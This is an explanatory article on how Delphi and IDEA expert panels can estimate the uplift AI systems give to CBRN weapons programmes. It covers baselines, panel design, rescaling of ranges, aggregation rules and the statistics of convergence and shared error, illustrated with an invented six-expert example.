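# Delphi and IDEA Panels on How Much AI Helps Weapons Development

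## AI weapons uplift and why experts are asked about it in rounds

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, have to judge whether a system would help someone make a weapon. This help is usually called uplift, which means how much more able an actor is to develop or use a weapon with an AI system than without it. Most of the concern is about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

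Researchers can partly measure how much an AI system helps an amateur who works from public sources by giving the system to one group, withholding it from another, and comparing the results. This mostly isn't possible for a state weapons programme. Its knowledge and the problems it is stuck on are secret, so no public test can settle how much an AI system would add. Researchers instead ask for the judgement of people who have worked on weapons or studied the programmes that made them. Delphi and IDEA are two procedures for collecting that judgement. Both ask each expert more than once and share the other experts' views between rounds.

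### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the difference between what an actor could achieve with an AI system and what the same actor could achieve without it. People tend to leave the second part, the baseline, vague. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measures uplift against public tools alone. In its trial, the participants without the model had the internet and an ordinary search engine. An early study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, also used the internet as its baseline (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot).

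OpenAI later chose a different baseline for its safety policy. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the policy's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which concerns meaningful help relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A 2021 baseline excludes the chatbots that the public has used since, whereas "public tools" includes each new generation of free AI systems as it arrives. The same system could therefore show a lot of uplift by the 2021 standard and hardly any against today's internet, even if everyone agreed on what the system can do. Two experts who assume different baselines without saying so will give different numbers, and both may be right.

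### Novices, trained scientists and states

The other thing an uplift question has to fix is whose ability is going up.

Most published thresholds and trials are about novices. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic, another AI developer, wrote a threshold for individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, Gupta and colleagues recruited people with less training, who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. A novice's baseline chance of success is close to zero, so it makes sense to state the uplift as a change in that chance, for example from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

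Unlike a novice, a trained scientist can already run a laboratory and read the literature, and mainly lacks the specialised experience that weapons work needs. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes two separate possibilities, that AI might help people with minimal expertise recreate known threats and that it might assist highly skilled actors. The post also names physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier for everyone. Experiments can study trained scientists, at least in part. Half of the 100 participants in OpenAI's early study were biologists with doctorates, though Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded medium- and high-skill users from theirs.

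Uplift is hardest to judge for state programmes. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold to its scaling policy for AI that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". (The policy has since changed, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.) A state's baseline is high because, unlike a novice, it can hire specialists and keep them for decades, build its own facilities, buy or make materials under its own laws, and use records of earlier work that no outsider has read. Given enough time, many such programmes would succeed without AI.

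This is why the chance of success is a poor measure of a state's uplift. Take an invented programme that has a 90% chance of producing a weapon within fifteen years. No AI system can raise that figure by more than ten percentage points. But the same system might bring the expected date forward by three years, or let the programme keep its date with half the staff, and a neighbouring government would care about either. It is better to state the uplift as time, money or staff saved. These units aren't interchangeable, because a programme can use the same gain to finish sooner or to save money or staff, so whoever writes the question has to specify which one is meant.

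To estimate how many months AI would save, an expert needs to know where weapons programmes lose time, and outsiders rarely do. Saving six months on design work does not bring the weapon any closer if the programme is waiting for material the whole time. Veterans of such programmes and intelligence analysts may each know something different about where the delays occur.

### What goes wrong with one meeting or one survey

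Bringing experts together in a workshop is a sensible way to find out which questions matter, but it is less suited to producing a numerical estimate. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) used five workshops with experts in AI safety and in deterrence to draw up the research agenda in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*.

In *Delphi*, written at the research institute where the method began, Dalkey (1967) complained that a committee's view follows whoever talks most, and that success in swaying a group has no significant correlation with competence in the problem. He also complained of "noise", meaning irrelevant or repeated material that buries the useful remarks, and of a pressure to agree that encourages compromise. Rank makes these problems worse. If the former head of a weapons laboratory speaks first and says "two years",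 a junior analyst who privately thought two months has to contradict a superior in public or keep quiet.

Hearing a figure also distorts people's own estimates, because they tend to start from it and adjust too little, even when they know it has little basis. Psychologists call this anchoring. Dalkey and his colleague Olaf Helmer, whom Sustainability Methods quotes, also noticed that people in face-to-face groups had "a tendency to defend a stand once taken".

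When experts each fill in a questionnaire alone, no one can dominate the group or anchor the others with an early estimate, but they also can't share what they know. Suppose five experts estimate how many months an AI system would save a state programme, and they write 2, 3, 3, 4 and 24. The median is 3 and the mean is 7.2. The expert who wrote 24 may know of a step where programmes lose years and AI would help, or she may have misread the question and added up working months across a whole team. Someone who sees only the five numbers can't tell which, and neither can the other four experts, who would probably want to know.

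### Delphi

Delphi is an attempt to keep the privacy of the questionnaire and still let information travel. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, first tried it in 1951 on a question about strategic bombing. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, give it four necessary features. (Dalkey counted three, because he treated the repetition and the feedback as one.)

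**Anonymity.** The experts answer privately, on paper or by computer, and never learn who gave which answer. This is meant to make them judge each idea on its merits rather than on its proposer's standing.

The organisers usually ask the same questions two or three times. Experts can change their answers without losing face because nobody knows what they wrote before.

**Controlled feedback.** Between rounds, the organisers send the panel a summary of its answers. In the classical form, this is the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Experts whose answers fall outside that range may have to explain them, and the organisers circulate the explanations without names. This filtering is meant to keep out the noise of a meeting. Many studies drop the explanations and feed back only averages. Rowe and Wright advise against this and recommend asking every panellist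 for reasons, because people who give similar numbers may have quite different reasons for them.

The **statistical group answer** is the mean or median of the last round. No member has to endorse it, and every member's opinion counts, including those of quiet members.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) sets out the arithmetic behind that last feature. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel. If the true figure lies below the median, the half or more of the panel who answered at or above the median are at least as far off as the median is. The same reasoning applies if the true figure lies above it. So an organiser who can't tell the good experts from the bad does no worse, on this measure, by taking the median than by picking one expert at random. This guarantee is weak, because the whole panel may be far from the truth and the median with it. Dalkey also pointed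 out that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one of its members.

At RAND itself, Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted users to drop it until experiments had established its validity. The method spread anyway, especially in medicine. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend that AI developers use it to estimate the likelihood of key risks, with reasons always given for the numbers. They add that unprecedented events are especially hard to forecast, and that outside experts often need confidential information that the company may not trust them with. On a panel about state weapons programmes, secrecy restricts both sides, because the experts also hold secrets.

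### IDEA

A drawback of anonymity is that panellists often want to know something about each other and talk directly, to understand an answer or settle a difference. Khodyakov (2023) gives this as the reason people created modified versions of Delphi that include discussion. For example, two experts who understand "state programme" differently would find this out faster by talking than by reading a written summary.

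IDEA, one of these variants, stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Each expert makes a private estimate, the panel discusses the results with a facilitator, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the final estimates with a formula. The method grew out of requests from the Australian government for better judgements on biosecurity. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues write in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, test the reasoning and share evidence, and "not to reach consensus".

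Like IDEA, the original Delphi design did not aim for agreement, though people often present this as a difference between the two. Dalkey expected a spread of opinion in the final round, and Rowe and Wright call it a mistake to add rounds in the hope of forcing agreement among experts who have good grounds to differ. IDEA does differ from how many people use Delphi. Koessler and Schuett, for instance, have the rounds continue until the panel agrees or the answers stop changing. The real novelty in IDEA is that the experts talk to each other, which brings back some of the dangers of a meeting. Rowe and Wright warn that in the nominal group technique, an older relative of IDEA that also puts a conversation between private estimates, the most vocal or eloquent members may get more weight than they deserve. As a safeguard, IDEA has everyone write down a number before the conversation starts and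 write the final one alone.

| | Private answer before hearing others | How reasons travel | Private answer afterwards | Group result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open meeting | No | Aloud, unfiltered | No | Whatever the room settles on |
| One-shot survey | Yes | They don't | No | Mean or median |
| Delphi | Yes | In a written summary without names, if the organisers ask for reasons | Yes, often more than once | Mean or median of the last round |
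| IDEA | Yes | In a facilitated discussion | Yes, once | Final estimates combined by formula |

### Learning or herding

Answers in a Delphi exercise nearly always converge. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported pronounced convergence in most cases: answers varied widely in the first round, and the spread narrowed steadily afterwards. This narrowing may mean that the answers are improving.

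In the second round, the five experts might write 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The one who had written 24 may have seen from the feedback that she had misread the question, in which case the panel has removed a mistake. Or she may have known of a step where programmes lose years, but given way because her four colleagues all disagreed with her. The panel would then have lost the only real information it had. The five numbers are the same in both cases.

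Experts learn when they revise their estimates between rounds because of new evidence or reasons, and this tends to reduce error. They may also herd, moving toward the group's answer only because the group holds it, which narrows the spread of answers without reducing their error.

The case for asking experts in rounds depends on how much of the change in their answers comes from learning, which the method's own inventors could not determine. In 1967 Dalkey named three causes of convergence that were clearly at work (social pressure, thinking about the problem again, and information from the feedback), but he could not yet tell how much each one explained. When the true answer was on record, he found that the median moved toward it more often than not, but otherwise he could report only that opinions converged. Nobody can look up whether an AI system would save a secret weapons programme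 two months or two years, so convergence on that question is not by itself a reason to believe the panel.

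## How an IDEA panel runs, with a worked example

Suppose a government wants to know how many months an AI system would save a state weapons programme that would take 60 months without it. It asks a small team to put the question to six experts using IDEA. The programme, the panel and the panel's numbers are invented, but the steps are real and mostly follow the guide by Hemming and colleagues.

The guide allows two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the panel, with at most 20 to 30 questions. The team needs a problem owner (here the government), a coordinator, a facilitator to lead the discussion and an analyst to process the numbers. One person can fill several of these roles, although Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, think it better if the facilitator and the analyst have no stake in the decision. At least two specialists,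 ideally from outside the panel, check the draft questions for ambiguous wording.

### Recruiting

Age, publications, memberships and colleagues' recommendations are very poor predictors of who will estimate well, according to Hemming and colleagues. The best predictor is past accuracy on closely related questions, but organisers rarely have that information. Their guide therefore recommends accepting anyone who can understand the question and concentrating on recruiting a varied panel. Differences in specialisation, education, age, gender and background serve as a proxy for different ways of thinking. The invented panel might include a retired weapons designer, an intelligence analyst, a production engineer, a historian of past programmes, an export-control specialist and someone who tests AI systems.

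Advice on panel size varies. Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20 people, but report that groups gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12. Hanea and colleagues put the useful range at 5 to 12, and say the current practical advice is 4 to 10. One odd answer can swing the result in a group of fewer than five, while discussion is hard to manage in a group of more than 12 and each new member adds little. Some experts will drop out, so it makes sense to recruit a few extra.

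A Delphi panel can be much larger than an IDEA panel because its members don't have to talk to each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, each expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. A panel this size can cover many professions and regions, but 272 people could not question each other's reasoning in one meeting.

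The main difficulty with questions about AI uplift is finding people who know both AI and the field it is applied to. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. They expect experts in both AI and biology to be scarcer than experts in both AI and cybersecurity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, also describes a shortage of people with both kinds of expertise. One possible remedy is to bring in superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The report leaves open whether they can usefully estimate something as technical as how much AI helps with one step of a cyberattack.

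*Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a more radical remedy, using language models instead of people in every role, including the mediator's. The models differ only in the personas the researchers assign them. This makes a panel easy to repeat, but it doesn't help much with a secret weapons programme, because a model given the persona of a retired weapons designer doesn't have the designer's memories.

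### Briefing and practice

The panel starts with a meeting, by telephone or in person, at which the team explains the purpose, schedule and method. Many experts dislike putting numbers on their judgements or doubt that the exercise is worth doing. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to acknowledge these objections openly and explain that the data the experts would prefer don't exist. The team also explains the main rule of the first round, that experts may consult any person or source except each other.

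The experts then try some practice questions to get used to the format. The answers have to become available quickly, so organisers often ask about the weather or share prices. Questions from the experts' own field are closer to the real task, but they can start a long debate before the panel has begun. Hanea and colleagues suggest using both kinds if possible, though they say this advice comes from good practice and not from formal studies. Apart from some work with undergraduates, they know of no proof that training and feedback improve a panel's estimates.

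Organisers disagree about how much background material to hand out at this point. Hemming and colleagues would keep it back until after the first round, because experts may anchor on any figure in it, even an irrelevant one. Murray and colleagues gave their experts as much context as they could from the start, including incident reports and past rates of similar events. Sharing material early makes it more likely that everyone is thinking about the same situation, but it makes the first answers less independent. An uplift panel has to give the experts at least the baseline, which here is the 60 months.

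### The four-step question

The experts now make their first estimates alone. A panel that works remotely gets about two weeks for this. For a quantity such as months saved, each expert answers four questions in a fixed order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number of months?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number of months?
3. Realistically, what is your best guess?
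4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest values?

The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage useless bounds such as 0 and 60, which would cover every possible saving. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside her own range, which people rarely believe.

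An expert gives her lowest value, then her highest, and only then her best guess, because she can anchor on her own figure too. If she begins with a best guess of 6 months, her range will probably be too narrow. Starting with the bounds means she first has to think about how the AI system might save almost no time, perhaps because the programme spends years waiting for material, and then about how it might save a lot.

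*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the four-step format, in which experts give a range and then rate their own confidence in it. In the older three-point format, the organisers choose the confidence level, such as 80%, and experts give a range to match. In two of the paper's three studies, public health specialists (21 and 24 people) predicted rates of infectious disease. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in earlier research. Two of the studies suggested that the four-step format works better than the three-point one by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the real advantage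 could be negligible or very large.

These results support letting experts set their own confidence level, but they don't show that the order of the questions matters. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested that separately in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*. They randomly assigned members of the public in Canada and the United States to give their best guess either before or after the other three answers, and analysed results from 550 of them. The questions asked for percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. In eight of nine comparisons, the order made no significant difference to the accuracy of the best guess. When the researchers pooled their three experiments, the average error was slightly smaller with the best guess last, at about 20 percentage points compared with about 22. Asking for the best guess last didn't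 make the ranges wider or better calibrated, and ranges rescaled to 80% confidence contained the truth only 62% to 67% of the time.

Experts may gain more from the exercise than members of the public answering trivia questions, because they know more reasons why a value could be high or low, but there is little evidence for this. Hanea and colleagues, who recommend always asking for bounds, call the idea that doing so improves the best guess "a sensible but insufficiently tested intuition" for one-off events. The bounds are useful anyway because they show how certain an expert is. A best guess of 6 months with a range of 5 to 7 expresses much more certainty than the same guess with a range of 0 to 30.

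Some uplift questions ask for the probability of a single event, such as the programme succeeding within four years. For these, the experts give only a lowest, a highest and a best probability. Organisers drop the fourth question because it would ask for the probability that a probability lies in some range, which few people can answer sensibly.

They also write down the reasons for each answer, which takes far longer than writing the numbers. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. AI risk models often need more. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one model of ransomware attacks had ten factors, and experts estimated each at five levels of AI capability, so each person gave 50 best guesses, each with a range and a rationale. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take an expert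 up to a month of part-time work. To avoid exhausting the experts, they let them complete both rounds in their own time.

### Putting the ranges on one scale

When the first answers arrive, the analyst looks for mistakes, such as a lowest value entered in the box for the best guess, or an answer in tonnes where the question asked for kilograms. The analyst checks apparent errors with the expert who gave the answer.

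The ranges also need converting, because each expert chose her own confidence level. Someone who is 60% sure of a range and someone who is 95% sure of the same range don't believe the same thing. The analyst stretches or shrinks every range to a common level, usually 80% or 90%, with this rule:

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

L is the expert's lowest value, B is her best guess and U is her highest value. C is the confidence she stated, and S is the common confidence level.

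The production engineer on the invented panel gives a lowest value of 2 months, a highest of 14 and a best guess of 6, and she is 60% confident in the range. The analyst wants 90% ranges, so S/C is 90/60, or 1.5. Her lowest value is 4 months below her best guess, so the new lower bound is 6 − (4 × 1.5) = 0. Her highest value is 8 months above it, so the new upper bound is 6 + (8 × 1.5) = 18. The graph that goes to the panel shows her range as 0 to 18 months, with her best guess still at 6.

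The rule assumes that a range's width grows in proportion to the expert's confidence, which is only roughly right. For a bell-shaped distribution, going from 60% to 90% confidence widens the range by a factor of nearly 2, so 0 to 18 may well be too narrow. Hemming and colleagues accept the approximation because it is easy to explain and because, in their experience, fitting a proper curve hardly changes the graphs or the discussion that follows. The rescaled range mainly helps the panel compare answers, and an expert who thinks it misrepresents her opinion can change it in the second round.

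The rule can also produce impossible values. If the engineer had given a lowest value of 1 month, her new lower bound would have been −1.5 months. Analysts normally cut a range off at its physical limit, but here the team would first have to decide whether zero is a limit, since an AI system that gave bad advice could delay the programme. Hanea and Hemming's *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol* lists physical bounds and very low confidence levels among the method's recurrent difficulties. If an expert is only 50% confident, the rule stretches her range by a factor of 1.8.

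### Feedback and discussion

Each expert receives the group average, the written comments, and a graph of everyone's best guesses and ranges, labelled with codenames. Experts can see from the graph that one person answered 24 and is very sure of it, or that two people's ranges don't overlap, which the median and quartiles of a classic Delphi wouldn't show.

The experts then discuss their answers, with the facilitator pointing out contrasts and asking what could make the true value high or low. On the invented panel, the clearest contrast is between the answers of 2 and 24. Because the graph shows only codenames, the expert who answered 24 can argue for a large saving without revealing that the answer was hers, though on a panel of six the others may guess. The facilitator has to find out whether the two experts disagree about the AI system, about where the programme loses time, or about what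 counts as a month saved. They can explain their reasoning only as far as disclosure rules allow.

Hemming and colleagues give a real example of how this step can change an estimate. They asked a group to estimate how many crown-of-thorns starfish there were on one part of the Great Barrier Reef. The first-round mean was 10.16, because one expert gave a very high answer while all the others gave best guesses of 0.50 or less. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates, including the one with the high answer, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The example shows why Hemming and colleagues prefer to discuss an outlier, and would remove one only if it were plainly impossible. Showing that IDEA makes panels more accurate in general would take tests on many questions.

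Organisers can hold the discussion in person, on a call, by email or on a web forum. Email is cheap and lets people take part from anywhere, but experts lose interest and some arguments never get resolved. People who attend a workshop are usually more willing to accept the result, but workshops cost more and busy experts may not come. Hanea and colleagues know of only a handful of studies that compare remote and face-to-face panels, and think the evidence is too weak to strongly recommend either.

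There is even less evidence about who should facilitate. Hanea and colleagues assume that an experienced facilitator handles a group better but have found no study of this. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, superforecasters led the online workshop and questioned the specialists about their reasons. This seems a sensible role for superforecasters, who are good at reasoning about probability but know less about the subject, because a facilitator doesn't need to supply the answer.

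### Second estimates and when to stop

After the discussion, every expert answers the questions again in private. The production engineer might keep her 6 because she heard nothing that changed her mind. The analyst leaves out anyone who answered in the first round and then dropped out.

IDEA stops here, whereas a Delphi may run for more rounds. In SHELF, another established protocol, the experts discuss their first estimates and then agree on a single distribution for the group. Hanea and colleagues say there isn't yet enough evidence to show that any of these variations is more reliable than the others. One clear advantage of a fixed stopping point is that the organisers can't keep asking until they get an answer they like.

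The team sends the results to the panel for a final check before reporting them. Hemming and colleagues want the report to include each expert's second estimate alongside the group figure, so readers can see how much the experts still disagree.

### Turning six answers into one

The six experts' final best guesses are 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 and 24 months. The analyst could combine them in at least three ways.

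| Rule | Calculation | Group estimate | Estimate if the 24 had been 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 + 24) / 6 | 8.5 months | 14.5 months |
| Median | Halfway between 4 and 6 | 5 months | 5 months |
| Geometric mean | Sixth root of 2 × 3 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 24 | About 5.9 months | About 6.9 months |

Suppose the government's policy is to restrict any AI system that would save such a programme at least six months. The mean is well over that threshold, the median is under it, and the geometric mean is under it by less than four days. All three are calculated from the same experts' answers, so whether the government restricts the system depends on which formula the analyst chooses.

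The mean is the right choice if each of the six answers is equally likely to be true and the harm grows in proportion to the months saved, because it then gives the expected saving. It is also the usual choice in IDEA. Its weakness is that a single high answer can raise it a lot. Here, the expert who wrote 24 contributes 4 of the 8.5 months.

The median makes sense if the organisers think an extreme answer is more likely to be a mistake than an insight. Raising the top answer from 24 to 60 months, for example, wouldn't change it. On the starfish question, the first-round median was already 0.50 or lower, so using it would have achieved most of the improvement in the mean without any discussion. But the median also discards the size of a correct warning. It would stay at 5 months even if the 60-month answer came from the one expert who had worked in such a programme.

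The geometric mean suits a panel whose members are wrong by factors rather than by fixed amounts. It treats the gap between 3 and 6 as equal to the gap between 12 and 24, because each is a doubling. Guesses about unfamiliar quantities are often wrong in this way, since one person may be ten times too high and another ten times too low. But if anyone answers zero, the product of the six numbers is zero and so is the group estimate. "No saving at all" is a reasonable opinion about an AI system, so an analyst who uses this rule has to decide beforehand how to handle zeros.

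The language-model panels in *Scalable Delphi* have the same problem, and the paper lets whoever will use the estimate choose the summary rule. This is fair as long as the user chooses before seeing the answers. An official who already has a view on restricting the system can otherwise look at all three results and pick the rule that supports her view.

The analyst also has to combine the ranges. Most IDEA panels average the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, which is simple but can produce a range that no expert finds plausible. Suppose the expert who answered 2 has a range of 1 to 3, and the one who answered 24 has a range of 18 to 30. Averaging gives 9.5 to 16.5, which overlaps neither range. Murray and colleagues avoid this by fitting a distribution to each expert's answers, then repeatedly choosing an expert at random and drawing a sample from that expert's distribution. The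 combined result keeps both opinions and shows the gap between them. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the bounds did poorly in comparisons that drew on 73 earlier studies, but they keep it for now because participants understand it. When experts fall into separate schools of thought, it may be better to show the decision-maker each view without combining them.

### Equal weights or earned weights

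All of these calculations give the six experts equal weight. The main alternative is Roger Cooke's method, usually known as the Classical Model, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, and the experts don't. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how the method works.

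For every question, an expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the first, a 50% chance it is below the second and a 95% chance it is below the third. The values divide the possible answers into four bands, which she expects to contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If she is well calibrated, the truth should fall in these bands about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times over 20 test questions. If it falls in the two outer bands eight times instead of two, she is overconfident and gets a low calibration score. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could look well calibrated by making all her ranges very wide. The two scores together determine her weight.

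On the invented panel, the expert who answered 24 matters most. If she did so badly on the test questions that she earned no weight, and the other five did equally well, the mean would fall to 5.4 months and the system would pass. If she earned 40% of the weight and the others shared the rest evenly, the mean would rise to 12.8. (Cooke's method actually combines whole distributions, but the best guesses are enough to show the effect.)

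Cooke's original method has no second round, and the experts never learn what the others answered. IDEA panels can still apply his weights to their final estimates. Hanea and Nane report that equal weights often do about as well when only the central estimate matters, but that earned weights do better when the aim is to describe the uncertainty. Hanea and colleagues cite an analysis of 322 experts in 63 professional studies, which found that earned weights gave better calibrated and more informative results most of the time. They advise against basing weights on anything else, including self-ratings, peer ratings and citation counts.

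The choice of test questions then matters a great deal. Hanea and Nane say the best ones come from the same subject as the real questions and have answers that will appear shortly after the panel meets, such as vaccination rates a month before the official report. Unpublished figures from the same subject and upcoming figures from a neighbouring one are acceptable, while old figures from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. The test questions should also have the same format as the real ones, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. A couple of studies suggested that experts who were better at estimating single quantities were worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

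A panel on state weapons programmes can hardly meet these conditions. No programme will soon disclose how much time an AI system saved it. Records of programmes that ended long ago might provide questions, but the historian on the panel has probably read them, and they date from before AI could have helped. The results of forthcoming tests of AI systems would be new to everyone, but someone who predicts those well may know little about weapons production. Without suitable test questions, the invented team would have to weight its six experts equally, and it would have no data for choosing between 5, 5.9 and 8.5 months as the best summary of their views.

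## When a second round adds knowledge and when it only adds agreement

Experts on a panel make some errors independently and share others. Simple algebra based on this distinction shows when a second round of estimates can improve the panel's answer.

### Errors the panel has in common

Write expert i's estimate as

x_i = T + b + e_i

T is the truth, b is the error everyone on the panel shares, and e_i is that expert's private error. On the invented panel, the intelligence analyst might make a private error by misremembering how long an old programme took. But all six experts might have read the same history, and if it exaggerates the time programmes lose to design work, the whole panel may overestimate how much time an AI system could save.

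When the team averages n estimates, the private errors partly cancel, because some are too high and others too low. The shared error is in every estimate, so it is in the mean at full size. Suppose the private errors are independent of each other and of b, and both kinds average out to zero over many questions. The variance of the mean's error (its average squared size) is then

σ_b² + σ_e²/n

where σ_b² is the variance of the shared error and σ_e² is the variance of one expert's private error. Adding experts shrinks only the second term.

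If both kinds of error are typically 6 months, a single expert is typically off by about 8.5 months (the square root of 36 + 36), the mean of six experts by about 6.5, and the mean of a hundred by just over 6. The extra 94 experts remove less than half a month of error, and the typical error stays above 6 months however large the panel is.

Another way to see this is to ask how many independent experts a panel is worth. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated*, give a formula for this from earlier work by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler:

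n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. It is 0.5 in the example, so six experts are worth about 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under 2.

Real values of ρ are hard to find. Broomell and Budescu quote correlations of 0.6 among 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its page sales, and above 0.8 in some sports and economic forecasting. But those are correlations between opinions, which can be high because the experts are all correct. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied 698 experts on 40 panels who answered questions with known answers. The study measured where the truth fell within each expert's stated distribution, and the mean correlation between experts was 0.39. At that value, the formula makes six experts worth about two independent ones, and an infinitely large panel worth about 2.6. This is only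 a rough guide, because Cooke's measure isn't an error in months, and a correlation across questions misses any error that is the same on all of them.

Experts make correlated errors partly because they have similar training and methods, but in Broomell and Budescu's model the information they use matters more. The model treats an opinion as a weighted average of several pieces of evidence plus some noise. If the pieces are highly correlated, experts will agree even if they weigh them quite differently. A panel with six professions may therefore be less varied than it looks. The public record of a secret programme is thin, so outsiders from any profession are likely to rely on the same few accounts. A detailed briefing pack, like the one Murray and colleagues gave their experts, can also cause shared errors if something in it is wrong.

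The panel's own answers can't reveal b, because the experts' answers differ only because of their private errors. Six experts could answer 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 months when the truth is 30. In Cooke's data, agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

### What moving toward the group does

Now let the experts see the group mean, m, and revise. Each of them moves some fraction w_i of the way toward it, where 0 means she keeps her answer and 1 means she adopts the mean. Her new estimate is x_i + w_i(m − x_i), and averaging over the panel gives

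new mean = m + (1/n) × Σ w_i(m − x_i)

If every expert moves the same fraction w of the way toward the mean, w factors out of the sum, leaving the sum of the differences from the mean, which is always zero. The mean therefore does not change, while the gap between any two experts shrinks by the fraction w.

The invented panel's first-round answers are 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 and 24 months. If all six experts move halfway toward the mean of 8.5, their new answers are 5.25, 5.75, 6.25, 7.25, 10.25 and 16.25. The range (highest minus lowest) falls from 22 months to 11, and the mean stays at 8.5, but the median rises from 5 to 6.75. The invented policy restricts any AI system that saves at least six months, so a government that goes by the median would now restrict this one, although the experts have learned nothing except the group average.

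The median rises because four of the six experts start below the mean and move up toward it. The geometric mean also rises, from about 5.9 to 7.8. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) describes the same effect in a mathematical model where people keep moving toward the group mean. In that model, stronger influence leads to a higher final geometric mean. Whether this improves the group's estimate depends on where the group started.

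Suppose instead that only the two experts with the highest estimates move halfway, to 10.25 and 16.25. The mean then falls from 8.5 to about 6.9, and the median stays at 5. The new mean is more accurate if the true figure is 4 months and less accurate if it is 20. The revised numbers don't show who was right in either case.

The panel's mean falls when experts with high estimates move toward it more than those with low estimates do, and rises when the low ones move more. It can improve only if it moves toward the truth. This requires the experts on the side of the mean away from the truth to move more than those on the other side, but not so far that the mean overshoots. The common claim that the less accurate experts have to move more is nearly right but has exceptions. Suppose the truth is 8 and the panel's mean is 8.5. An expert who wrote 2 is further off than one who wrote 12, but if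 she alone moves halfway to the mean, the mean rises to about 9.0, which is further from the truth.

A second round can also make individual experts more accurate without improving the panel's mean, in which case a government that uses only the mean gains nothing. Suppose the truth is 6 months and all six experts again move halfway to the mean. The typical error of an individual expert (the root of the average squared error) falls from about 8.1 months to 4.6, while the error of the mean stays at 2.5. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, argues that individuals nearly always become more accurate when they exchange information, even if the group average hardly changes.

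### Stubbornness as a weight

Rearranging the formula shows that expert i's weight in the new mean is (1 − w_i + w̄)/n, where w_i is the fraction by which she moved and w̄ is the panel's average. In the example where only the top two experts move, their weights fall from 16.7% to 11.1% each, while the other four rise to 19.4% each. A second round therefore gives more weight to experts who move less, which helps only if they are more accurate, whereas Cooke's method weights experts by their scores on test questions.

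Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) proved a general version of this in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*. When everyone has equal standing in the network, the average improves, roughly speaking, if the more accurate people are harder to influence, and gets worse if they are easier to influence. The best weights are proportional to accuracy (one divided by the variance of each person's error), so a slightly better expert who never revises their estimate may end up with too much weight.

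Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds*, are more pessimistic. In their model, influence helps only when the group's initial error is large, and in most cases it makes the outcome worse. The organisers of an uplift panel don't know how large the initial error is, because measuring it would require knowing the answer the panel is meant to estimate.

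Tian and colleagues also assume that the first estimates are independent and right on average, so their model has no shared error. With b added back, the new mean is T + b plus a weighted sum of the private errors. All of b remains because the weights always sum to one. Changing the weights could offset b only by favouring experts whose private errors happen to run the other way, and someone would have to know who they are. If all the first answers are on the same side of the truth, moving toward the mean cannot reach it, because every new answer stays inside the old range.

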